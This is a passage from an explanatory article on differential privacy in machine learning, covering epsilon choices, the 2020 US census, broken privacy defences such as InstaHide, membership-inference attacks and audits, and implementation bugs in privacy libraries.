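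Experts don't agree on a safe epsilon. The panel that Pilgram and colleagues convened considered epsilon an adequate measure of risk only when it is close to zero. In the 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines, Near and colleagues reported a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but noted that many deployed systems used values between 1 and 20. Ponomareva and colleagues call anything below 10 "a reasonable choice". Given the table above, an epsilon of 8 is hard to justify by the formal limit alone.

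Defenders of larger values of epsilon point out that the limit describes the worst case. Real attackers rarely know every other record and often see only the final output. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method with a claimed epsilon of 1. When the researchers attacked it to measure its leakage, the highest lower bound they found for epsilon was 0.131. The system may leak much less than the guarantee allows, or a better attack might find more. Anyone who uses such a test to justify a large epsilon is again trusting that the attacks were strong enough.

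An epsilon also means little without the *unit of privacy*, which is whatever counts as one record in the definition. VaultGemma's epsilon is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Protecting $k$ records at once multiplies epsilon by $k$, so a short document with seven copies has an epsilon of up to 14, which raises $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 7 to over a million. A person whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee for that address.

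Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit whenever possible. A customer might mention the same bank account number in many conversations with a banking assistant, and a model could learn the number even if each conversation has its own guarantee. Protecting each user's data as a unit still doesn't always protect each person, because one person may have several accounts, and an email can contain other people's secrets. Protecting everyone perfectly would require labelling each example with every person it concerns, which Ponomareva and colleagues say is almost never possible.

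Two guarantees with the same epsilon and unit may still differ in strength, because some researchers compare datasets with and without a record, while others compare datasets in which one record replaces another. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the replacement version about twice as strong for the same epsilon.

NIST published its final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims in March 2025. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, in which each level depends on the ones below. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top. The algorithm, the correctness of the code and the security of the system are in the middle. The threat model, control of access to the data and how the organisation collected the data are at the bottom. A small epsilon on the published statistics doesn't help if a thief steals the raw records. The guidelines don't prescribe a single trade-off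 between privacy and usefulness. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said in NIST's announcement.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau had to make these choices in public. It must publish detailed population counts, but the law forbids it from revealing any individual's answers. In 2010 it protected those answers mainly by swapping some households between areas before producing the tables.

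Bureau researchers later tested that protection. They searched for individual records that would produce a selection of the published 2010 tables. Each record listed a person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 46% of the population, the reconstructed record exactly matched a confidential one. The researchers then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases containing names, and confirmed that they had correctly identified about 17% of the population, or 52 million people. Cohen and colleagues consider this a much more significant demonstration than their own attacks on Diffix.

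For 2020, the Bureau switched to differential privacy. It kept each state's total population exact but added noise to the population counts for smaller areas. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that none were negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the reconstruction experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), they simulated how often random guesses would match real people and concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches. In a large block, for example, a guess of "35-year-old woman" will often match at least one resident.

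This was a fair criticism of the 46% figure, which is an average and can mislead just as average accuracy scores do in membership inference. John Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau replied in 2023 with *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, which showed that an attacker could verify, from published data alone, that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. These blocks included 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. An attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than by guessing from the local population. This answers the objection about chance, though people may still disagree about how much harm such a disclosure does.

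Other critics worried about accuracy. In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues tested a trial release and found that the noise prevented map-makers from drawing districts with precisely equal populations, and that the trial data systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed areas. The Bureau raised its total epsilon from 12.2 in that trial to 19.61 in the redistricting data it published, including 17.14 for data about people.

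Adjusting the noisy counts afterward, known as post-processing, can't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can bias the statistics. If nobody from some ethnic group lives in a block, noise is equally likely to push the count above or below zero. Replacing negative counts with zero leaves only the overcounts, so other counts have to be lowered to keep the totals right.

Raising epsilon invited the opposite objection, that the new system promises very little. At an epsilon of 17.14, the ratio in the definition can reach 28 million. But *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that this total covers everything the Bureau publishes about a person, and that an attacker trying to make one particular inference may face a much tighter limit. The paper calls it a common mistake to believe that a single number has to summarise the whole guarantee.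 Abowd and colleagues also attacked the new system and reported that it withstood reconstruction, while a stronger form of swapping with similar accuracy did not. The public case for the 2020 system therefore depends on tests as well as on its epsilon.

### What a correct guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not hide facts about populations. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is known to an attacker as a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, so the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. This may harm her, but the attacker would have reached the same conclusion even if she had stayed out of the study. A definition that prevented such inferences would also prevent researchers from learning that smoking is dangerous.

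The guarantee also covers only the data that went through the private algorithm. Developers often train a language model on public web text in the ordinary way, then use DP-SGD to adapt it to a smaller private dataset. If the model has already memorised somebody's phone number, the later private training doesn't erase it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues argue that this approach can mislead people, because text on the public web may still be private. Someone may have posted it by mistake or without the consent of the person it describes. Sinha and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the start.

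The Enron emails show how unclear the boundary between public and private data is. A US regulator made these messages from the bankrupt company's employees public. Ponomareva and colleagues mention this "public corpus" as something a developer could use instead of real users' emails, but *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* uses it as the private dataset that needs protection.

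That paper also shows why developers are reluctant to give up public data. Its method uses some of the private data to choose the best mixture of public datasets for the initial training. In the language experiments, this choice mattered more than the amount of private data left for adapting the model. Better public data can therefore make private training much more useful, but the guarantee then covers less of what the model has learned.

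### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma shows what it costs to put all the training data inside the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
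| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the training data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

To test whether VaultGemma copied its training data, the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly so. They found no such cases, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had some. This test only detects long copied passages, so it can't rule out that the model learned a short personal detail that appeared in many documents.

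In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of factual accuracy that standard tests can miss. They adapted a language model to Wikipedia articles it had not seen, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and checked what share of its claims the real articles supported. On AI topics, the share was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so the model adapted with an epsilon of 8 had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The differences on science topics were smaller.

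Human reviewers confirmed the pattern. In the better AI articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of those from the model with an epsilon of 16. Yet the private models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who looked only at perplexity could have thought that privacy had not made the models worse.

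The guarantee is supposed to cause some of this loss. A fact that appears in only one record may be somebody's secret, and DP-SGD treats it the same as a harmless fact about a chatbot. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. The models generated false claims in place of the facts they had failed to learn. This would be dangerous in a hospital, where the case for protecting the training data is also strongest.

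## Why did cheaper defences pass their own tests and then fail?

Training with DP-SGD makes models less accurate, and in 2020 the loss looked too large to be practical. A 2020 presentation from Princeton University reported results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier got 94.8% of test pictures right, and one trained with DP-SGD got 72.0%. Many researchers therefore gave up formal guarantees and looked for defences that would resist realistic attacks with less loss of accuracy.

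Using a defence without a security proof can be reasonable. Aerni and colleagues point out that engineers routinely use the cipher AES, although nobody has proved it secure and slower alternatives have better theoretical support. But outside cryptographers try hard to break a cipher before people rely on it, whereas the privacy defences below had been tested mostly by their own designers.

### InstaHide

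*InstaHide*, a 2020 paper by Huang, Song, Li and Arora, offered "a simple encryption of training images" with only a minor effect on accuracy. A hospital could encode its scans and let someone else train a model directly on the encodings. The method treats each pixel as a number between −1 and 1, and encodes a picture in three steps:

1. Choose another private picture and a few public ones. The strongest version blends six pictures in all, four of them public.
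2. Blend the pictures pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1. Blend the labels of the two private pictures with the same weights.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel at random.

The hospital makes a new encoding of every picture for each pass through the data. The designers conjectured that extracting significant information would take about $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of public pictures and $k$ is the number of pictures blended into each encoding. With a million public pictures and $k = 6$, that is $10^{24}$ steps. They also published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures.

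Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered all 100 pictures almost exactly in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). They began by removing the signs. If random flips turn pixels of 0.4, −0.7 and 0.2 into −0.4, −0.7 and −0.2, anyone can take the absolute values and get 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The flips hide only whether each number was positive or negative. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) shows a photograph of a cat that is still obviously a cat after its signs are removed. Carlini thinks the designers flipped signs because doing so resembles the one-time pad, a provably secure form of encryption. Flipping signs is secure for a message made up only of 1s and −1s, because the sign is then the whole message.

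The attackers next worked out which encodings shared a private picture. Each encoding contains two private pictures, so each of the 100 pictures appears in about 100 encodings. The attackers trained a neural network on encodings they made themselves, and it was right 91% of the time about whether two encodings shared a picture. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group and was right 96% of the time.

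The last step was to solve equations. The blended labels usually reveal the weights, so the attacker knows how much of each private picture went into an encoding. Suppose pictures A and B have the values 0.8 and 0.2 at some pixel, and two encodings contain them in different proportions:

| Encoding | Contribution of A and B | Added by public pictures | Value the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
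| Second | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

The attacker ignores the public pictures and solves $0.5a + 0.3b = 0.48$ and $0.2a + 0.6b = 0.27$, which gives $a = 0.86$ and $b = 0.16$, close to the true values. The challenge supplied 5,000 equations for 100 unknowns at every pixel, so the errors from the public pictures largely cancelled out. The real equations are harder to solve because the signs are missing, and the attackers had to search for a solution by gradient descent. Carlini estimated that the attack cost under $20 in rented computing time.

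The designers had suggested blending more pictures for extra security, but this makes the attack work better, because many public pictures added together look more like featureless noise, which is easier to average away. They had also suggested releasing fewer encodings of each picture. Carlini and colleagues built another attack that needs only one encoding, provided the attacker has the set of public pictures. In a test that blended each private picture with three public ones, this attack identified all three in 69% of cases and could then subtract them.

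The sign flips even introduced a new weakness. The challenge's software generated them with an ordinary random number generator, and anyone who works out such a generator's internal state can predict its later output. The attackers worked out the state for about $4 and undid every flip. Publishing absolute values instead would have prevented this attack.

Bell Labs still chose InstaHide from 208 proposals for its $50,000 second prize, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. The designers had told the judges about the attack. Carlini objected that the original paper never defined privacy, so nobody could refute its claims until the challenge appeared four months later. The paper's theorem proved only that *some* collection of pictures would be hard to recover, whereas differential privacy protects every collection.

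The senior author, Sanjeev Arora, replied that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". The designers also argued that their challenge was unusually demanding because it published the encodings. In federated learning, an attacker would see only gradients calculated from the encodings, and the published attack did not cover that case. The objection is fair, but it leaves users to guess which settings are safe.

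Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that randomly altering the pictures before encoding them easily defeated the first attack, but they then broke the altered version with a new attack. Pleșa, Clérot and colleagues proposed a more recent successor to InstaHide in *Augmented Mixup Procedure for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Training*. It disturbs the pictures before blending them so that the equations become ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the inputs cause huge errors in the solution. They report that reconstruction quality fell substantially in their own tests, but their theory covers the average case and doesn't establish how well the scheme protects unusual pictures.

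### Could a better encoding work?

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to other encodings. An encoding that supports many kinds of learning helps an attacker recognise what was encoded. If one kind of encoding lets a company train useful classifiers for animals, vehicles, indoor scenes and many other things, an attacker can train them too. Given one encoded picture and two candidates for the original, the attacker runs the classifiers on the encoding and chooses the candidate that better fits their answers. The more accurate the classifiers are on encoded pictures, the more often this succeeds.

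A more general theorem covers any method of encoding a whole dataset. If people can learn even slightly from the result, an attacker can find two datasets that differ in one example and tell their encodings apart slightly better than by guessing. The guaranteed edge is only about 0.03 percentage points for 1,000 examples, but cryptographers would still reject an encryption scheme with such an edge, because they expect the attacker's advantage to be practically zero. The theorem doesn't rule out differential privacy, which permits edges of this size. These results also don't prove that an attacker can always reconstruct the pictures.

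### "Privacy for free"

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICML, proposed protecting privacy with dataset condensation. This technique for making training faster replaces a large training set with a small artificial one that trains a reasonably good model. With 50 artificial pictures per class, for example, a model can exceed 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

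Dong and colleagues defined their attacker much more clearly than InstaHide's designers did. The attacker sees the artificial pictures and the model trained on them, knows what kind of data the pictures came from, and tries to tell whether a particular record was in that data. They offered a proof that one record has little effect on the model, and experiments in which the attacker's advantage over guessing fell to about zero.

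Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found serious errors in both. The experiments compared condensation with a naive alternative, training on a randomly chosen 1% of the real pictures. They scored each by the attacker's advantage, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack:

| Method | Advantage reported in 2022 | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|
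| Condensation | 1.06% (± 1.20) | No correction needed |
| Random 1% of the pictures | 92.8% | 1.6% |

The comparison had used two different tests. Suppose a hospital holds records on 1,000 patients and trains a model on ten of them. An attack that recognises those ten perfectly but can only guess about everyone else does hardly better than chance across all 1,000 patients and 1,000 outsiders. Tested only on the ten patients and ten others, the same attack looks highly effective. Dong and colleagues had tested condensation on the full set of pictures, but the naive method only on the pictures it used and an equal number it did not, a difference their paper mentioned. When both methods were given the same test, condensation had no statistically significant advantage.

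The naive method still fully exposes the ten patients despite the corrected figure, so an average this low is poor evidence of privacy for either method. To test a harder case, Carlini and colleagues removed all but one or two pictures of one class, condensed the data and trained models on the result. An attacker could tell every time whether the second picture had been in the data.

The proof assumed that training picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's total loss rises. Ordinary training doesn't work this way. A procedure that did would already be differentially private if the loss were bounded, so the proof assumed much of what it needed to show.

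The proof also covered a simplified kind of condensation that only shifts a starting set of records until its average matches that of the full dataset. One of the two starting sets was a random sample of real records. If the sampled patients' average bill is $14,100 and everyone's average is $14,000, this method subtracts $100 from each sampled bill and publishes the results. Patients outside the sample are well protected because the method barely uses their data, but those inside it have almost no protection.

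Models trained on condensed data were also less accurate, reaching 59% on CIFAR-10 compared with over 96% for the best ordinary models. Researchers had already reached 64% and 66% using DP-SGD with an epsilon of 2, which provides a real privacy guarantee.

### LiRA and the most exposed picture

Both defences look worse when a tester asks about particular records instead of averages. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in the same 2021 paper that proposed scoring attacks at a low false positive rate. Simple membership attacks use one threshold for all pictures, so they mistake an easy picture for one the model has seen. LiRA calibrates itself to each picture:

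1. Train many shadow models, half with the target picture in their training data and half without it.
2. Record how confident each one is in the picture's label, converted to a scale on which the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained on the picture and another to the rest.
4. Get the real model's score and calculate how much more likely it is under the first curve than under the second.

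Suppose the scores for an odd photograph average 6 when it was in the training data and 2 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the real model's score is 5, the likelihood ratio is $e^{4}$, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photograph, the averages might be 8 and 7.8, with the same standard deviation. A score of 8 is higher than the odd photograph's, but the ratio is only 1.02, so it is almost no evidence of membership.

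Aerni and colleagues used LiRA to measure how unevenly a model leaks. The extreme case is their deliberately absurd "name and shame" defence, described earlier. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, an attack's true positive rate against this defence can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass any standard test.

Real models have a milder form of the same problem. The researchers used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the risk to each picture separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall. It succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most vulnerable picture. The most vulnerable pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

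### Five defences retested

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they want to test. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 canaries that imitated the most exposed pictures and trained 64 models per defence, each with a random half of the canaries. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. This gave up to 32,000 guesses, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

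Mislabelled pictures make good canaries for ordinary classifiers. A model that has never seen a particular cat labelled "truck" will call it a cat, so confidence in "truck" gives the picture away. But a canary that exposes one defence may reveal nothing about another, and the same is true of attacks. The researchers therefore studied how each defence worked:

- **HAMP** replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA relies on those scores, so it found little. An adapted attack ignored them and checked how often the model correctly classified 18 slightly shifted or mirrored copies of a picture. This nearly tripled the measured leakage even before the researchers added canaries.
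- **RelaxLoss** stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Standard LiRA with mislabelled canaries was enough to defeat it.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns about each picture only from models that never saw it. Its designers had proved that this reveals nothing to someone who asks only about that picture. The proof overlooked near-duplicates, because a model that saw a mislabelled picture may pass the wrong label on through its twin. The designers thought such pairs were unlikely, but CIFAR-10 contains some.
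- **Self-supervised learning (SSL)** trains most of the network without labels, so mislabelled canaries don't work. The network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, and the adapted attack measured that similarity. The canaries were photographs from a different collection.
- **Data-free distillation (DFKD)** trains the final model only on artificial pictures, with labels from a model that saw the real ones. Earlier researchers had argued that it was private because the artificial pictures did not look like the originals.

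The table shows the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Standard LiRA, ordinary pictures | Adapted test with canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SSL (the leakier of two versions) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
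| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD looked the most private of the five in the standard test but was the second least private in the new one. People had judged it by how its synthetic images looked, which is a poor guide to privacy for the same reason that distance checks are a poor guide for synthetic tables.

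Aerni and colleagues used one dataset and don't claim that their attacks are the best possible, but better attacks could only make the five defences look worse. Planted canaries may exaggerate the danger to ordinary people, but the 20,000-model experiment found equally exposed pictures in CIFAR-10 itself, at least for undefended models, and real datasets also contain odd and mislabelled records.

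### Why did DP-SGD win without a useful guarantee?

The five defences were presented as more accurate than DP-SGD at a reasonable level of privacy, but none of their designers had compared them with a DP-SGD model that exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and reduced the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the five defences, though DFKD and SELENA were still slightly more accurate. This version of DP-SGD leaked far less than any of the five.

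The defence's epsilon was over 100 million, which guarantees nothing, since even an epsilon of 8 permits a nearly perfect attack. The protection came from clipping and noise and would have been the same if nobody had calculated an epsilon, so one could conclude that proofs don't matter much.

The result supports only the narrower conclusion that this epsilon was useless. The proof was still useful because it requires DP-SGD to limit each example's influence, and mislabelled and unusual pictures need that limit most. The other defences mostly reduce typical leakage, which may be why they did so badly on canaries.

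Without a meaningful epsilon, DP-SGD is an empirical defence, so a better attack could raise the 9.5% leakage. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. The protection can also disappear abruptly. Raising accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased the leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%, which is worse than SELENA's at a lower accuracy. Only the canary test revealed this leakage, which a real guarantee would have limited in advance.

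This trade-off may be unavoidable. Aerni and colleagues cite a proof by Vitaly Feldman that, when data contain many rare cases, the most accurate classifiers have to memorise some labels.

### The same mistake with adversarial examples

Defences against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, had already failed in the same way. Early defences seemed robust because their designers tested them with attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Aerni and colleagues cite two papers on the subject, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

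Such attacks often follow the model's gradient to find a harmful alteration. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model more robust, so the standard attack fails but a different attack succeeds. HAMP similarly scrambled the confidence scores that LiRA uses.

The precedent doesn't show that every empirical defence fails. Aerni and colleagues note that many people prefer adversarial training (training a model on altered inputs) to provably robust methods, because it produces more accurate models and still gives some protection against known attacks.

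### Patients in medical models

CIFAR-10 contains pictures of frogs and lorries, so a leak from it harms nobody. In June 2026, *Nature* published a study of medical models by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They used seven datasets of X-rays, other medical images, electrocardiograms and hospital records, and trained 200 models on each. For every record, they compared the scores from models trained on it with the scores from the others, and calculated

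$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The odd photograph in the LiRA example would have an AUC of 0.998 and the easy one 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each patient's risk is the highest AUC among that patient's records, because recognising even one record shows that the patient was in the data.

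In every dataset, attacks were highly effective against a few patients, even though the average result was close to guessing. If one patient in 1,000 has an AUC of 0.998 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.5005. Scoring attacks across the population at a very low false positive rate did not solve the problem.

Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a much larger and more accurate one. The collection has no patient identifiers, so the researchers treated each photograph as a separate patient.

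The risk also fell unevenly across groups. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset, and Black patients appeared 31% more often. In a breast-screening dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed records as overall, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. Small groups tended to be overrepresented, which fits the earlier finding that unusual records leak most.

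These attacks need only the finished model's prediction for the target record, so keeping the hospitals' data in separate places would not stop them. But the attacker must already have at least part of that record, and someone who holds a patient's X-ray may know the diagnosis anyway. In tests with emergency records, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a patient was in the training data may reveal little if the model was trained on the general population.

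Memorisation can also harm patients without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), a follow-up published in September, found that training on a patient's past records changes a model's predictions for that patient's future records, even after the patient's health has changed. People who contributed their data could therefore be misdiagnosed because the model's predictions depend partly on who they are rather than on their disease.

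Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy, and stronger noise reduced the risk to patients in their tests. But with an epsilon of 1 for each *record*, some patients were still more exposed than the guarantee would allow for a single record. Those patients had contributed several records, so the guarantee had not failed. Full protection would require a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

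## Do formal guarantees hold in the code that claims them?

The guarantee in the medical study held, but others have turned out to be false. A system meets its stated epsilon only if the proof is valid, the system satisfies the proof's assumptions, and the code implements the algorithm the proof describes. Researchers have repeatedly found unmet assumptions and incorrect code, and in at least one case the proof is also in doubt.

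### Turning an attack into a measurement

Differential privacy limits how well any membership attack can do, and a *privacy audit* uses this limit in reverse. Rearranging the earlier formula for true and false positive rates gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right)$$

If an attack makes the right-hand side larger than the claimed epsilon, the claim is false. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every record, so the auditor can choose the most revealing one.

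Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its designers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, which beat the best previous results by a factor of 30. The audit had three steps:

1. Take a picture of a digit, give it the wrong label and add a checkerboard pattern in one corner.
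2. Train 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 pictures, and another 100,000 on the same pictures plus the altered one.
3. Guess that a model has seen the altered picture if its loss on that picture is below 2.64.

This rule flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and 174 of those trained without it. With 174 false alarms, an epsilon of 0.21 would allow only about 216 correct detections.

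Putting the observed rates into the formula gives an epsilon of 3.3, but some of that could be luck. An attack with one correct detection and no false alarms would give an infinite epsilon, which would mean nothing. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to find which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed counts. Here the true positive rate was almost certainly above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, so

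$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274}\right) \approx 2.80$$

The chance of error was below one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues had chosen the picture and the threshold in preliminary experiments, then discarded those models so that they wouldn't count lucky results twice. They trained far more models than they needed, since about 1,000 would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence, in roughly eight hours on one graphics processor.

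A bug in the code made the noise 4,096 times too small. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 pictures, which divided each picture's gradient by 4,096. It clipped these smaller gradients, but then divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much one picture could affect the result. The designers accepted the finding and began to fix the code. Adding the right amount of noise made the model much less accurate, so much of its apparent advantage had come from the bug.

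Unlike InstaHide, backpropagation clipping came with a precise claim and public code, so outsiders could refute the claim in one experiment and then find the faulty line.

### Auditing with fewer models

Training 1,000 copies of a large language model for an audit is impractical. Auditors also want a *tight* lower bound on epsilon, one close to the true value, because a loose bound can miss a false claim. In a 2021 audit, Milad Nasr and others let the attacker choose the whole dataset, which can make the trained model useless. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) achieved tight estimates on standard datasets while only doubling the computation. Its strongest attacker still has unusual powers, such as seeing the model after every training step and inserting a gradient of its choice.

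*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) cut the number of models an audit has to train to one. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the uncertain ones. If the training satisfies a claimed epsilon of 1 with negligible delta, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. An auditor who makes 100 guesses should average no more than about 73 correct, so 95 correct guesses would refute the claim.

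Auditing in one run saves work, but *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the resulting bound is not tight in general, even for the simple bell-curve noise that DP-SGD uses. Researchers are still trying to improve the bound, for example in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026).

### Gaps in the noise

Proofs about Laplace noise assume that the noise can be any real number. Computers usually store *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits and therefore gaps between the values they can represent. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that an attacker can use these gaps to infer the values the noise is meant to hide.

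He illustrates the idea with noise that is always an even number. Suppose a hospital has 10 patients with some disease if Alice is one of them and 9 otherwise. If the published count is even, Alice is in the data, however large the noise was. Real noise has a subtler pattern. Programs usually generate it by taking the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1, and rounding makes some results come up repeatedly and others never. The missing values are different when the true count is 10 than when it is 9, so the last few digits of an answer can rule out one of those counts.

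All four general-purpose systems for differential privacy that Mironov examined had this flaw, and adding more noise did not fix it. Even at an epsilon of one millionth, where an answer should reveal practically nothing, almost 40% of answers ruled out a neighbouring count. Mironov used this to attack a system called PINQ. He asked how many records began with each possible character, repeated the question until only one count was possible, and then moved on to longer prefixes. He recovered a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total epsilon below one millionth.

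Rounding the noise before adding it does not fix the problem. If the noise is always a whole number and the true answer is either 3 or 3.5, the digit after the decimal point shows which it is. Mironov instead rounded the *noisy answer* to a coarse grid, with steps about as large as the typical noise, and proved that the privacy guarantee then holds in floating-point arithmetic with a very slightly larger epsilon.

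Developers were slow to learn from this. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, carried out a similar attack on bell-curve noise, including the noise in models trained with differential privacy. According to a 2023 presentation at a USENIX computing conference, the developers of the OpenDP software library had fixed its precision flaws. IBM's Diffprivlib library included Mironov's repair for Laplace noise but no fix for other kinds, and the SmartNoise Core library would never get a fix because its developers had abandoned it.

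### Sums that go wrong

The amount of noise also has to match the sensitivity. In theory, a sum of values between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 1. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) showed that the sensitivity can be much larger on a computer, and that essentially all libraries therefore added too little noise.

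One cause is overflow. An 8-bit number can hold values from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 takes it back to 0. If everyone else's values add up to 255, one more person with a value of 1 changes the total by 255, which is too large for noise designed to hide a change of 1. Casacuberta and colleagues constructed a dataset of about 131,000 records for the 64-bit integers that many programs use. Its true sensitivity was more than 65,000 times the assumed one, so the real epsilon was larger by the same factor.

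Rounding causes similar trouble because it can make the sum of the same records depend on their order. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, starting from 1,000 and adding 4 a hundred times leaves the total at 1,000, because each 1,004 rounds back down. Adding the 4s first gives 400, and then adding 1,000 gives 1,400. In one example with standard 64-bit floating-point numbers and about a billion records, one person could change the sum by 33 times the assumed limit. Mironov had already warned about such sums in his 2012 paper, but most developers seem to have overlooked his warning.

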